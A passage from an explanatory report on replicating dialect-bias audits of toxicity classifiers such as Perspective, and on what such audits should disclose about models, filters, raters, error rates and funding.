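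After the shutdown, nobody will be able to run Perspective on new text. Someone who repeats Welbl and colleagues' experiments with a current model will need another classifier, both to filter the training data and to score the output. If the results differ from those of 2021, the cause could be the model or the classifier. Scoring the 2021 output with the new classifier would help separate the two, but only if that output was saved. Even a close imitation of Perspective could give different results on long replies, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters.

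Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check some older results and to see how closely a replacement matches Perspective on AAE, but they can't use it to score new chatbot replies. The archive contains record numbers instead of the texts, so researchers have to get the texts from the original sources, and some posts may no longer be available.

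Studies that used human raters are easier to repeat. To repeat Xu and colleagues' comparison of how models continue AAE and SAE openings, an auditor needs only the openings, the models and new raters.

### What an audit should disclose

An audit report should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whom the results apply to:

- The exact versions of the model and filter, the test dates, the filter strength or cutoff, and all instructions to the model. A version name may not be enough. OpenAI's moderation service has a "latest" label, and the company can change the model behind it.
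- Who wrote the prompts, which varieties they speak, how they were recruited and paid, and how the paired versions differ in swearing and formality.
- The counts for all four combinations of dialect and filter setting, including refusals, blocked replies and discarded drafts.
- False positives and misses for each variety, with the number of cases, an interval for each rate, and the gap that equal treatment would produce.
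- Who judged the replies, how often they disagreed, and what the auditors did about it. The interview study states openly that one linguist made all the judgments and that no AAE speakers were available.
- Any automatic judge, its error rate on each variety, and any training data it shares with the filter.
- Who paid for the audit and whether the auditors sell a competing product.

Auditors should save every reply so that others can score it again when today's classifiers are gone. They should publish a sample of the prompts but keep the rest private, because developers could otherwise train a filter to pass the test. They should also replace the prompts regularly, since slang changes quickly and a filter that handles current slang may fail on newer words.
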